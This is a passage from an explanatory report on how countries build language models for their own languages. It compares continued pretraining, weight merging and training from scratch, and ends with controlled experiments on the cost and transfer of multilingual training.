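|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before | 54.0 | 76.9 | 13.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama after the mixture | 69.5 | 75.4 | 28.1 | 36.8 |
| Llama after Estonian only | 64.1 | 67.0 | 34.3 | 18.1 |
| Apertus 8B before | 63.6 | 72.9 | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| Apertus after the mixture | 68.0 | 74.4 | 27.4 | 37.4 |

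The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The Estonian-only model was the best at translating into Estonian, so it had learned to write the language. But it was the worst at translating into English, and it scored 5.4 points lower on the Estonian tests than the model trained on the mixture. The Basque result was similar, though that experiment used an older base model and a less ambitious mixture.

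Dorkin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the mixed run was also several times longer. The extra training could account for part of its lead, and the runs don't show whether English, code or mathematics helped most. When 74 Estonian speakers compared pairs of answers from the finished chatbots, they had no significant overall preference. They preferred the version trained on the mixture only for following a series of instructions.

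Repeating the Estonian text hardly helped. The Estonian average was 69.5 after one pass, 70.2 after two and 70.4 after three, and the human judges saw no improvement from the second pass. This is disappointing for small languages, since repetition is the cheapest way to make up for scarce text.

A Swedish study from August 2026 shows that replay matters even when the base already writes the language well. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) adapted Mistral's Ministral 3 models to journalism with 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, about 8.5 billion tokens. They tried the articles alone and with every combination of code, English and general Swedish text, each making up 10% of the mixture. These are the average scores of the 3-billion-parameter model on six newsroom tasks, such as writing headlines and answering general-knowledge quizzes:

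| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 39.7 |
| News only | 37.0 |
| News and code | 40.0 |
| News and English | 40.0 |
| News and general Swedish | 40.1 |
| News, code and English | 40.0 |
| News, code and general Swedish | 41.3 |
| News, English and general Swedish | 39.0 |
| News and all three | 41.5 |

Training on news alone made the model worse at news. The score fell to 39.0 when English and general Swedish were combined, which has no obvious explanation because each helped separately. This suggests that a difference of about a point can be chance. The 4.5-point gap between news alone and the full mixture is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

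Even the full mixture did not prevent forgetting in the larger, 8-billion-parameter model. After the equivalent of four passes, its average on the newsroom tasks had risen from 41.6 to 44.1, but its average on seven general Swedish tests had fallen from 58.7 to 45.9. LoRA did better here than in the Basque study, raising the newsroom score to 44.5 and lowering the general one only to 57.4. This is probably because the model could already handle Swedish and needed only a small correction, whereas Llama 2 had to learn Basque almost from nothing.

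### Borrowing the foreign chatbot's training

Continued pretraining normally starts from a base model, so the team has to do its own post-training. The foreign developer has usually done this already, with far more money, and published a chat version beside the base. A team can extract the difference by subtracting one set of parameters from the other, and then add it to the adapted model:

θ_new = θ_adapted + α (θ_chat − θ_base)

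Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters and α for the strength of the addition. The method needs no further training and takes little computing time.

Dorkin and colleagues post-trained their Estonian model on 766,000 examples, most of them English. It then averaged 57.6 on nine Estonian tests, against 51.0 for Llama's own chat version, but its average on six English tests had fallen from 68.8 to 63.3. They next added the difference between the weights of Llama's chat and base versions at half strength, which raised the English average to 66.5 and the Estonian average to 63.9. The Estonian gain is surprising because Llama's chat version is poor at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that the difference carries a general ability to follow instructions and reason, which complements the Estonian the model has learned.

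The Swedish team had mixed results from adding the borrowed difference. On the newsroom tasks, it raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA from 44.5 to 46.0 but lowered the fully retrained model's from 44.1 to 38.6. Borggren and colleagues note that full retraining had moved their smaller model's parameters more than twice as far as LoRA had, so the difference may no longer have fitted the model. But the addition helped the Estonian model, which had also been fully retrained. The results might differ because the Swedish team added the difference at full strength and did no post-training of its own.

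The method also increases dependence on the foreign developer. The Estonian team did not test the merged model for safety and warns users not to assume that it has inherited Llama's safeguards.

### What happened to English

Roussis and colleagues report that adapting Llama to Greek, which produced Krikri, raised its Greek score from 48.7 to 59.5 and its English score from 66.2 to 67.0. The Greek gain is solid and includes a rise from 33.4% to 53.8% on medical exam questions that the team had not translated from English. The English gain is doubtful, because four of the six published scores fell and the six average 66.8, not 67.0. The average rose because of a reading test called Belebele, on which Krikri scored 79.8% and Llama 71.5%. Llama's score looks too low, since Llama got 72.8% on the Greek version and Dorkin and colleagues measured 87.3% for it in English. Without Belebele, Krikri's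 English average is 0.9 points below Llama's.

Krikri's chat version shows a similar pattern. On a public English leaderboard it averaged slightly higher than Llama's chat version, 24.2 against 23.8, because post-training had made it much better at following instructions. It scored lower in mathematics, 11.8 against 15.6, and on a hard test of general knowledge, 25.7 against 31.1, so it had apparently lost some knowledge and mathematical skill.

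Bielik 11B v3, from January 2026, has the largest English gain, but it also differs most from its base model. Its developers started from Mistral 7B v0.2, stacked two copies of its 32 layers, and removed 14 layers at the join, leaving 50 layers and about 11 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on 1.1 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as for Krikri. The documents were 54% Polish and 20.5% English, with the rest in 30 other languages.

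| English test | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Bielik 11B v3 |
|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| Completing everyday descriptions | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| General knowledge | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Resolving pronouns | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| School mathematics | 34.7 | 74.2 |
| Average | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Mathematics accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. Without it, the average rises by 1.8 points, a gain that might be expected from making the model 50% larger. Ociepa and colleagues did not train an 11-billion-parameter version without the Polish text, so their results can't show how much that text hurt the model's English. The model's score on the Polish leaderboard rose from 38.8 to 55.2, however, which shows that a team can make a model much better at Polish and still finish with better English than it started with.

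The first Bielik shows that this is not automatic. It had 7 billion parameters and also came from the Mistral family, as Roussis and colleagues note. It averaged 50.0 on the same English tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B v0.1. On the Polish leaderboard it scored 34.3, below Mistral 7B v0.2, although its chat version did far better than a similar Mistral model on questions about Polish culture. Knowing more about Poland but doing worse on Polish tests with worked examples fits the pattern from the Basque study, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether the cause was the same.

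There is only weak evidence that the newest Bielik also became worse at Polish as it improved in other languages. Its base version scores 55.2 on the Polish leaderboard, compared with 58.1 for its predecessor. But on exam questions from a different collection, the score rose from 53.5 to 63.9 in Polish and from 44.8 to 60.6 across 20 European languages.

The next table gives the change in average score for each project. The tests differ, so only the comparison within a row is reliable.

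| Project and starting model | Change in the national language | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Basque only, Llama 2 7B | +1.5 | Not tested |
| Basque and English, Llama 2 7B | +6.7 | Not tested |
| Bulgarian, web pages as replay, Mistral 7B | +0.6 | −8.4 |
| Bulgarian, varied replay and branch-and-merge, Llama 3 8B | +9.2 | +2.4 |
| Krikri base, Llama 3.1 8B | +10.8 | +0.6 |
| Estonian only, Llama 3.1 8B | +10.1 | −9.9 |
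| EstLLM base, Llama 3.1 8B | +15.5 | −1.5 |
| EstLLM base, Apertus 8B | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| EstLLM chat version after merging, Llama 3.1 8B | +12.9 | −2.3 |
| Bielik 11B v3 base, enlarged Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +8.1 |
| Swedish news with LoRA, Ministral 3 8B | −1.3 on general tests, +2.9 on news | Not tested |

None of these English comparisons has error bars, but the standard error can be roughly estimated. If a model gets 75% right on a test of 1,000 questions, it is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. For the difference between two models averaged over three such tests, the standard error is at most about 1.1 points. EstLLM's loss of 1.5 points could therefore be chance, as could the gain for Apertus. The English average also moved by a point between the second and third passes over the Estonian text. However, Llama's scores fell on all three English tests, so a small real loss is more likely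 than none.

Krikri's change of 0.6 points is within noise, and so is the fall of 0.9 points without the reading test. Its chat version's drop of more than 5 points in general knowledge is probably real. Part of the loss in EstLLM's chat version is probably real too. It scored 16 points lower than Llama's chat version on the test of common misconceptions and 3.5 points lower on general knowledge, but matched or beat it on the other four tests. The losses of 8 and 10 points in the two runs that replayed only web pages or nothing are far too large to be chance.

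## Training from scratch for one country, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, teams in Finland, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands trained models from scratch instead of adapting foreign ones. This let them choose every document in the training data, and let the Dutch team ask the documents' owners for permission before using them.

Developers also wanted their own tokenisers. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (*Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, 2024) write that they knew of no tokeniser that suited Finnish, English and code together, so they built one from equal samples of each. Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues (*CroissantLLM*, 2024) measured the speed gained from a French and English tokeniser. On the same chip, their model produced 101 French words a second, while TinyLlama, a slightly smaller English model, produced 90 despite generating more tokens.

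The Dutch team also wanted to spread skills, so it published *System Architecture Document* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), a 109-page account of its training software for others to build on.

Newer models have overtaken all the models in this section and the rivals their makers compared them with. The test results are still useful because the teams chose very different training mixtures and published those mixtures.

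### Too little text, used several times

Before Poro, the University of Turku trained FinGPT, a family of models that learned only from Finnish text. The university had about 40 billion tokens of Finnish and repeated them about eight times, for 300 billion training tokens in all. The model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than the one with 13 billion, which suggests that there was too little useful text for the larger model.

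Luukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that repeated text loses value quickly after about four passes and adds nothing after about 40. They also estimate that a model with 34 billion parameters uses computing time most efficiently when trained on about 700 billion tokens. They had 32 billion tokens of Finnish, so a Finnish-only model of that size would have needed 22 passes to reach that total.

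| Model | Native text available, tokens | Average passes | Native share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | About 40 billion | 8 | 100% |
| Poro 34B | 32 billion | 4 | 13% |
| CroissantLLM | 304 billion | 4 | 41% |
| GPT-NL | 21 billion, later 61 billion | About 7 | 23% |

The last three teams filled the rest of the mixture mainly with English and code. The Poro and CroissantLLM teams also included pairs of translated sentences, hoping to help the models apply what they learned in English to the other language. Related languages are another source of training text, as in Sweden's GPT-SW3, but Finnish has no large close relative.

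Archives hold a lot of text that was never on the web, but much of it is hard to use. Poro's developers left out two collections from the National Library of Finland because copyright prevented them from sharing the text, which is largely why they had 32 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. The CroissantLLM team took out-of-copyright documents from the French national library but discarded most of them because of scanning errors. It kept 27 million tokens, less than 0.01% of its French text.

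### Poro: Finnish with English and code

The University of Turku and the Finnish company Silo AI trained Poro 34B on 1 trillion tokens. Slightly over half were English, about a third were code, 13% were Finnish and just under 1% were translations. At the speed they report on the LUMI supercomputer, an uninterrupted run would take 66 days.

| Model | Training tokens | Finnish tests | English tests | Code tests |
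|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 1 trillion | 66.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| FinGPT 8B | 0.3 trillion, all Finnish | 49.7 | 31.5 | — |
| Llama 33B | 1.4 trillion, mostly English | 53.4 | 60.0 | 37.7 |
| MPT 30B | 1 trillion, mostly English | 53.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 1 trillion, mostly English | 42.6 | 49.9 | 38.6 |

Luukkonen and colleagues conclude that Poro's Finnish benefited substantially from the other languages. They did not test this directly because they lacked the resources to train a second model without the English or the code. Poro also had four times as many parameters as the best FinGPT and was trained with far more computing power.

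Poro had already passed the best FinGPT model on the Finnish tests after 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its training. By then it had used slightly less computing than the 13-billion-parameter FinGPT (34 billion parameters × 100 billion tokens, against 13 billion × 300 billion). At a 13% share, about 13 billion of Poro's tokens would have been Finnish, against 300 billion for FinGPT. English and code had apparently replaced a great deal of repeated Finnish, at least on these tests.

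To compare the models' Finnish writing, Luukkonen and colleagues had them continue news headlines and thesis titles, then asked GPT-4 which of two texts was better. On news, GPT-4 preferred the larger FinGPT 53% of the time and Poro 34%, with the rest ties. On theses, it preferred FinGPT 50% of the time and Poro 40%. The researchers call the models roughly equal, but both versions of FinGPT won more often than Poro on both kinds of text. Llama 33B had beaten FinGPT on the Finnish tests, yet GPT-4 preferred its news texts to Poro's only 2% of the time. Many of those tests are multiple-choice questions translated from English, and some are arithmetic, so a model can do well on them without writing decent Finnish.

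Training on English probably improved Poro's ability to solve problems posed in Finnish, but there is no sign that it improved the model's written Finnish.

Training on Finnish and code together seems to have lowered Poro's English score by about 2 points or less. Poro scored 2 points below MPT and just above Falcon, which were both trained on the same number of tokens as Poro, although little more than half of Poro's tokens were English. The estimate is rough because the teams used different English text. Poro scored 9 points below Llama, but that comparison is less fair because Llama was trained on 40% more tokens and probably on better text. Llama also beat MPT by 7 points, and Finnish can't explain that gap because both models were trained mostly on English.

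The same Finnish groups later released Viking, which added the Scandinavian languages and Icelandic. In 2025 they built Poro 2 by continuing to pretrain Llama 3.1 instead of training a model from scratch.

### CroissantLLM: equal French and English

CroissantLLM offers a cleaner comparison because its closest rival, TinyLlama, is similar in size and was trained on as much data, but in a very different mixture. Researchers from French and Portuguese companies and universities trained CroissantLLM on France's Jean Zay supercomputer in 17 days. It has only 1.3 billion parameters but was trained on 3 trillion tokens, with 1.24 trillion each of French and English. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and was also trained on 3 trillion tokens, nearly all of them English and code. Its English came from the same collection as CroissantLLM's.

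| Test | CroissantLLM | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|
| English, average of 5 tests | 59 | 61 |
| French multiple choice, average of 5 tests | 50 | 42 |
| French answers and summaries, average of 5 tests | 31 | 35 |
| Translation into French | 46.6 | 21.2 |
| Translation into English | 42.8 | 33.1 |
| Questions about France, chat versions | 47.1 | 44.5 |

Giving French and English equal shares of the training text weakened CroissantLLM's English somewhat. Faysse and colleagues describe its English as almost equivalent to TinyLlama's, but it averaged two points lower on tests that barely respond to extra training in models of this size. Pythia, an English model with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on a tenth of TinyLlama's tokens and averaged 59, the same as CroissantLLM. The equal share for French lowered CroissantLLM's average by about as much as TinyLlama had gained over Pythia from ten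 times the text.

In return, CroissantLLM became much better at translating into French and at French multiple-choice questions. It did worse than TinyLlama at answering questions and writing summaries in French, even though it was trained on much more French. Faysse and colleagues found that base models did much better on these tasks if their training had included instructions. CroissantLLM's score rose from 31 to 36 after a short extra stage of training on instructions, so its earlier result was probably due more to a lack of training on such tasks than to weak French.

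The small lead on questions about France weakly supports the idea that a country needs native text to get cultural knowledge into a model. But the questions were in English and came from American websites, which may have favoured TinyLlama.

Before the main run, the team had also tested the mixture by training small models of three sizes on three mixtures. Code stayed at 20%, French made up 20%, 40% or 60%, and English made up the rest. The team then fitted a formula to the losses and checked its predictions with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Because the total was fixed, these runs separate the effect of the mixture from that of the budget. Raising French from 40% to 60%, and so cutting English from 40% to 20%, improved French only marginally and made English significantly worse.

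That asymmetry is partly arithmetic. Raising French's share from 40% to 60% gives the model 50% more French text, while cutting English's share from 40% to 20% halves the English text. A model also learns less from each additional token. Faysse and colleagues concluded that "multilinguality comes at a price" and that equal shares kept the losses in both languages small.

Several of CroissantLLM's makers went on to work on EuroLLM, which covers all the official EU languages.

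### Minerva and Salamandra

Italian developers also moved from training only on native text to training on a mixture. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) lists two Italian-only models, GePpeTto from 2020, trained on 14 gigabytes of text, and IT5 from 2022, trained on 215 gigabytes. Sapienza University's Minerva, from 2024, was half English. According to *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian, the same amount of English and 200 billion tokens of code. Its tokeniser produces fewer tokens per word than that of Mistral 7B, the French model whose design Minerva borrowed.

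Mistral 7B is the obvious model to compare with Minerva, but comparing their scores couldn't show how much training on Italian reduced Minerva's performance in English. Mistral has never disclosed how many tokens it used or in which languages, so nobody can separate the effect of the language mix from the effect of the amount of training data.

Minerva also shows that a team can train its own model from scratch and still rely on a foreign one later. Most of the collections its developers used to teach it to follow instructions were in English, and larger models had generated some of them. The developers then trained Minerva to give answers preferred by a scoring model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer Italian models have since appeared, including the one tested in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

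Spain's Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra from scratch on 35 European languages and code, in versions with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. It halved the amount of English and code in the training mixture, doubled the Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, and left the other languages unchanged.

Such a rule helps a large language like Spanish much more than Basque. In HPLT 3.0, the web collection described earlier, English has 5,000 times as much text as Basque. Halving the English text and doubling the Basque would still leave 1,250 times as much English.

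A model's performance in English is also a poor predictor of its performance in Basque. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) includes a reading test in which one model answered 87% of the questions correctly in English and 39% in Basque, while another scored 71% and 61%. Spain has continued this work under the name ALIA.

### GPT-NL: Dutch text with permission

GPT-NL tested how far a team could get with text it had a clear right to use. When training began on 16 June 2025, the team had 21 billion tokens of Dutch. That was less than the Finnish text used to train Poro, although Dutch has about four times as many speakers.

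More Dutch text became available during the first pass, raising the supply to 61 billion tokens. News publishers and the press agency ANP provided over 20 billion, according to Silicon Canals. The amount of text rated high quality tripled, from 15 to 46 billion tokens. Even the larger total is about half the amount of Czech text in HPLT 3.0, although Czech has fewer than half as many speakers as Dutch.

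Other text came from about 350 municipalities, provinces and water boards, and from public archives. The national library supplied out-of-copyright Dutch works (CENL, *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL*, 2026). The team rated the National Archive's scans, which include records of the Dutch East India Company, as low quality because about 8% of the digitised text was wrong.

The strict standard hurt the English data more than the Dutch. The team had 208 billion tokens of English, under 40% of what Poro used, and rated three quarters of it low or medium quality, while three quarters of the Dutch was rated high quality. One sample of the weaker English material is a scanned account of nineteenth-century missionary societies, full of misread characters. Dutch newspapers and councils had agreed to help, but the project had no comparable deals with British or American publishers.

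The team removed more data to comply with privacy rules. According to Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, it deleted email addresses and phone numbers and built filters for information about public figures. Some filters were too strict and excluded usable text. The developers were tempted to use more data to improve performance, but say they never seriously discussed lowering the standard.

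The finished model has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 1.98 trillion tokens, about 55% English, 23% Dutch, 14% code and 9% other languages. To reach even 23% Dutch, the team used its first Dutch texts almost seven times in the first pass alone. It wanted 35% Dutch in the final stage, when training settles and good text matters most, but by its own count the tokens used were 19% Dutch and 70% English.

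De Oliveira Filho and colleagues report these scores for the base model. The English and Dutch tests differ in difficulty, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Task | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 58 | 90 |
| Summarising | 67 | 61 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 66 | 51 |
| Finding names | 38 | 36 |
| Spotting ungrammatical sentences | 17 | 19 |
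| General knowledge | 10 | 2 |
| Common sense | 3 | −2 |

Guessing scores about zero on the last three tasks, so the model showed almost no knowledge or common sense in Dutch. The format partly explains this, because these tests ask for a single letter, which base models often handle badly. On another English test, about everyday physical tasks, GPT-NL got roughly 80% right, compared with 50% for guessing. But its Dutch scores for common sense and knowledge also stayed near chance in separate tests the team ran during training.

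These results can't show how much of the weakness comes from training on lawful data, because the team did not train a second model on ordinary web text and also used little computing power. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-NL took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, practically the same as GPT-3 in 2020. Computer Weekly reports that GPT-NL now beats GPT-3 at summarising, which is a modest achievement given the similar computing power and five more years of research to draw on.

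When GPT-NL was announced in November 2023, the partners planned to develop the model within a year, but training started 19 months later. Collecting text took much of that time, because the team had no template contract and had to persuade libraries, archives and publishers one by one. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes joint sessions with possible suppliers and a board on which they could help run the project.

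Training then lasted until the end of December 2025, more because of limited computing capacity than because of the licences. The team had 88 processors on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, and had to stop for maintenance and for other users.

Teaching the model to follow instructions raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Slides by GPT-NL (2026) describe about 10,000 specially written examples, with one person writing the instruction and another the answer. GPT-NL calls this Dutch set "quite small" and notes that the annotators found some tasks hard, such as simplifying a text. The Estonian team had used 766,000 examples, most of them in English.

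GPT-NL was still mostly in trials in late 2026. The first five trials began in February, and the national library began studying possible uses in June. On 10 November TNO described a test with the publisher DPG Media of whether the model could support journalists without changing their tone. The team had planned a wider release for the autumn, possibly through hosting companies.

It has no successor yet. The developers are looking into a more powerful multilingual model, called "GPT-EU 2+" in their slides. In February they were not yet actively collecting text for a second version, because the trials and the wider release came first.

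## Controlled experiments on the trade-off, 2024 to 2026

Most teams that built national models could afford only one full training run, so they never found out how the same model would have performed with a different data mixture. Researchers can test this by training hundreds of smaller models and changing one thing at a time.

### What most researchers believed in 2024

In the largest such study before 2025, *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2024), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to measure how training on other languages affects performance in each of 252 languages. Their results seemed to confirm the curse of multilinguality, which the XLM-R team had described in 2019. The paper won an award at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology.

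Chang and colleagues first trained single-language models on 1 million to 1 billion tokens, then trained others on the same text plus text in ten more languages. Each language kept all of its own text and its own tokeniser, so a worse result could not come from having less text or sharing a tokeniser, as it could for XLM-R. To compare languages, they converted each model's loss into the amount of text a single-language model would need to reach it. For example, if a model trained on 100 million tokens of Danish, plus text in ten other languages, did only as well as a Danish-only model trained on 80 million, adding the other languages would have had the same effect as removing a fifth of the Danish text.

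Adding a billion tokens in similar languages helped a language with 1 million tokens about as much as 22% more text of its own. The same addition hurt a language with 1 billion tokens as much as removing 63% of its text, and in some other settings the harm was equivalent to losing over 85%. Chang and colleagues blamed the models' limited capacity. In what is close to an argument for national models, they concluded that a model covering very many languages might not be the best choice for any of them, and that more targeted models could do much better.

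But the largest of these models had 45 million parameters, less than half as many as FinBERT and a two-hundredth as many as Prelude. If limited capacity caused the result, it is weak evidence about models of the size that countries now build.

### English at 40% and 60%

In October 2025, two groups published experiments with much larger models. Foroutan and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on English and 29 other languages.

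With the total held at 100 billion tokens, adding more English always lowered the English loss. The average loss in the other languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the mixture, and then it rose. Estonian, for example, had 2.0 billion tokens in the run without English, 1.2 billion at 40% English and 0.8 billion at 60%. At 40% English, the other languages had two fifths less text but about the same average loss, which suggests that the English text made up for much of the missing text.

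When the researchers instead held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, even 60% English did no harm. Estonian kept its 1.8 billion tokens throughout. The rise in the first series therefore came from the smaller amount of text in the other languages, not from English itself.

The 40% share of English is not a rule for other projects. It left 60 billion tokens for 29 languages in these runs, and a team with a hundred times the budget could use a much larger share of English and still have more text for each language.

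Test scores in the other languages did not fall in either series, even when the training data was more than 50% English. This is weak evidence, because models this small do badly on many tests. In a related experiment, the 3-billion-parameter models got at most 38% right on an English reading test where guessing would score 25%.

### From 25 languages to 400

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether the number of languages matters. They gave English 40 billion of 100 billion tokens in every run and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. In one set of runs the shares followed the supply of text. In the other, they used temperature sampling to raise the smaller languages' shares. These are the results in English for the 3-billion-parameter model:

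| Other languages | Loss, shares follow supply | Loss, temperature sampling | Tests, shares follow supply, % | Tests, temperature sampling, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

When each language's share of the training data followed the amount of text available, adding 375 languages had no effect on English. With temperature sampling, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 14.5 and 15.0 equally likely tokens.

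The first result is less impressive than it looks, because adding languages does little harm to English if the model hardly trains on them. When each language's share of the training data was proportional to the amount of text available, the 25 largest languages still had 55 of the 60 billion non-English tokens in the 400-language run. The other 375 shared 5 billion, an average of about 14 million each, which is far too little to learn a language well. Under temperature sampling, the 25 largest languages got 22 billion tokens.

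The researchers then repeated the comparison, but increased the training budget each time they added languages, so that the amount of text in the existing languages stayed the same. Under temperature sampling, the loss in those languages still rose, but by less than before. The reduction in text was therefore only part of the problem, and limited capacity or poor text in the smallest languages probably accounts for the rest.

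With 25 languages, the two methods gave almost the same English loss, but their test scores differed by 7 points, well outside the margin of error of about 1.9 points on each. Foroutan and colleagues think English benefits when German, French and other large related languages have more text. In a separate test with no English in the training data, English loss did fall as the share of the larger languages rose. But that benefit should also have made English loss differ between the two methods here. The two sets of runs may have differed in some other way, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns.

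### English, Russian and the order of training

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether a country building a model for a small language should add training text in a related language instead of English. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or both as the main language. English and Russian worked about equally well at shares of up to half the training data. At higher shares, which left little text in the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss.

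Each model also saw the other language, so the experiment did not cleanly compare English with Russian. The model with 40% English was also trained on 13 billion tokens of Russian, and the model with 40% Russian was also trained on 18 billion tokens of English. The smaller languages may have done better in the combined run simply because they had more text. Polish, for example, had 10.2 billion tokens when English and Russian each made up 20% of the mixture, compared with 7.9 billion in the English run and 7.1 billion in the Russian one.

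The order in which languages were introduced made little difference. In three runs, the 3-billion-parameter model spent the first quarter of its training on English alone, or on English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, before the other languages were added. One of these runs added the languages in three stages. Each time new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones rose temporarily. By the end, the average loss in the other languages was about the same as when the model had trained on all the languages from the start. The model did better in English in some runs, but only because those runs contained more English.

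*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) describes a similar outcome with just 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. Mixing the languages throughout training worked better than introducing them in turn. Giving one language a larger share worked better than equal shares, but the advantage shrank when the imbalance became extreme. These results apply to training from scratch. In continued pretraining, where a model can lose abilities it already has, English data early in training did protect the Basque model.

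### A formula for the cost of more languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much a model and its training have to grow when developers add languages. The team, from MIT, Google and other institutions, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Some used one or two languages, and others used 4 to 50 in equal shares. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

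L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text. A, B, α and β are positive constants, so a larger model shrinks the second term and more text shrinks the third.

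The effect of extra languages depends on φ and ψ, which Longpre and colleagues found to be 0.11 and −0.04. Because φ is positive, the second term grows with each added language, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. The third term shrinks because ψ is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer.

Suppose a team multiplies the number of languages by r and wants the loss in each to stay the same. The solution that takes the least compute keeps the second and third terms at their old values. To keep the second term constant, the number of parameters must grow by a factor of r^(φ/α). To keep the third constant, the text in each language must shrink to r^(ψ/β) times its old amount, a factor less than 1. Because there are r times as many languages, the total text grows by a factor of r^(1+ψ/β).

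With the fitted constants, a model covering four times as many languages needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens, or about a third less text per language. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so when the number of languages grows by a factor of r, compute grows almost proportionally, by a factor of r^0.97.

The EU has 24 official languages, so a useful example is a team that goes from 2 languages to 24. Here r is 12. Since 1.4 is about 4^0.24 and 2.74 is about 4^0.73, the parameters grow by 12^0.24, or about 1.8, and the tokens by 12^0.73, or about 6.1. The starting size in this table is an illustration:

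| | 2 languages | 24 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 7.3 billion |
| Training tokens in total | 1 trillion | 6.1 trillion |
| Training tokens per language | 500 billion | 254 billion |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²³ |

Training the joint model takes about 11 times as much computing as training a model in English and one other language. If 23 countries each trained their own two-language model, they would together use about twice as much computing as the joint model needs. Most of that saving comes from training on English once instead of 23 times. But the joint model has 1.8 times as many parameters as a two-language model, so every answer takes more computing to produce, even for an authority that writes only in Polish.

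Such a project would also run out of text. HPLT 3.0 has about half of the 254 billion tokens needed for Czech, and only a tiny fraction for Maltese and Irish. The formula doesn't account for repeated text, so it probably understates the difficulty for small languages.

The estimate is also sensitive to ψ, which is close to zero. If ψ were exactly zero and everything else stayed the same, the 24 languages would need 12 times the tokens and about 22 times the compute.

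### Why one study finds a cost and the other almost none

Foroutan and colleagues found that adding hundreds of languages can leave performance in English unaffected, but Longpre and colleagues found that performance fell in every language, most of all in English. Most of the disagreement comes from how the two groups divided the training text and what they held fixed.

In the experiments behind the formula, every language had an equal share of the training text, so each added language got as much as English. Foroutan and colleagues always gave English 40 billion tokens, and when they set the shares by how much text each language had available, the new languages took almost nothing from the other large ones either. If the formula held for 400 languages, going from 25 to 400 with equal shares would need about 15 times the computing. Adding the same languages with a few million tokens each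 is a much smaller change.

The two groups also used different baselines. Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language, using a tokeniser made for that language, with a model trained on 420 languages, where English made up 5% of the text and most other large languages about 1.4% each. The multilingual model needed more compute to reach the same loss, especially in English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Switching to a multilingual tokeniser added some of this extra compute even when the model was still trained on a single language. Foroutan and colleagues used the same multilingual tokeniser for all their models, so their comparisons could not detect this effect.

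For a national model, the relevant step is usually from one language to two, which by the formula takes about 1.2 times the parameters, 1.7 times the tokens and just under twice the computing. A Polish team would therefore need almost double the computing to match an English-only model in English and a Polish-only model in Polish. Without the extra computing, it has to accept a higher loss in at least one language, mainly because that language gets less text. This fits the results of Foroutan and colleagues, who also avoided harm by training for longer.

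*ÜberWeb* (2026), a study from DatologyAI, argues that many losses blamed on multilingual training come from bad data rather than competition between languages. In its experiments with pairs of languages, better English text improved test results in 12 of 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% of the original score. Better text in the other languages improved English results by 1.2%. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion matches what Foroutan and colleagues suspected about the smallest languages.

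It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger models. Longpre and colleagues found that interference between languages shrank as models grew, which is encouraging for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. However, national teams often build models with about 8 billion parameters and train them for very long. Prelude had about 1,100 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 33 for Foroutan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models. In the formula, more text shrinks only the third term, so a small model trained for very long still has the part of the loss that comes from competition for capacity.

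### Which languages help each other

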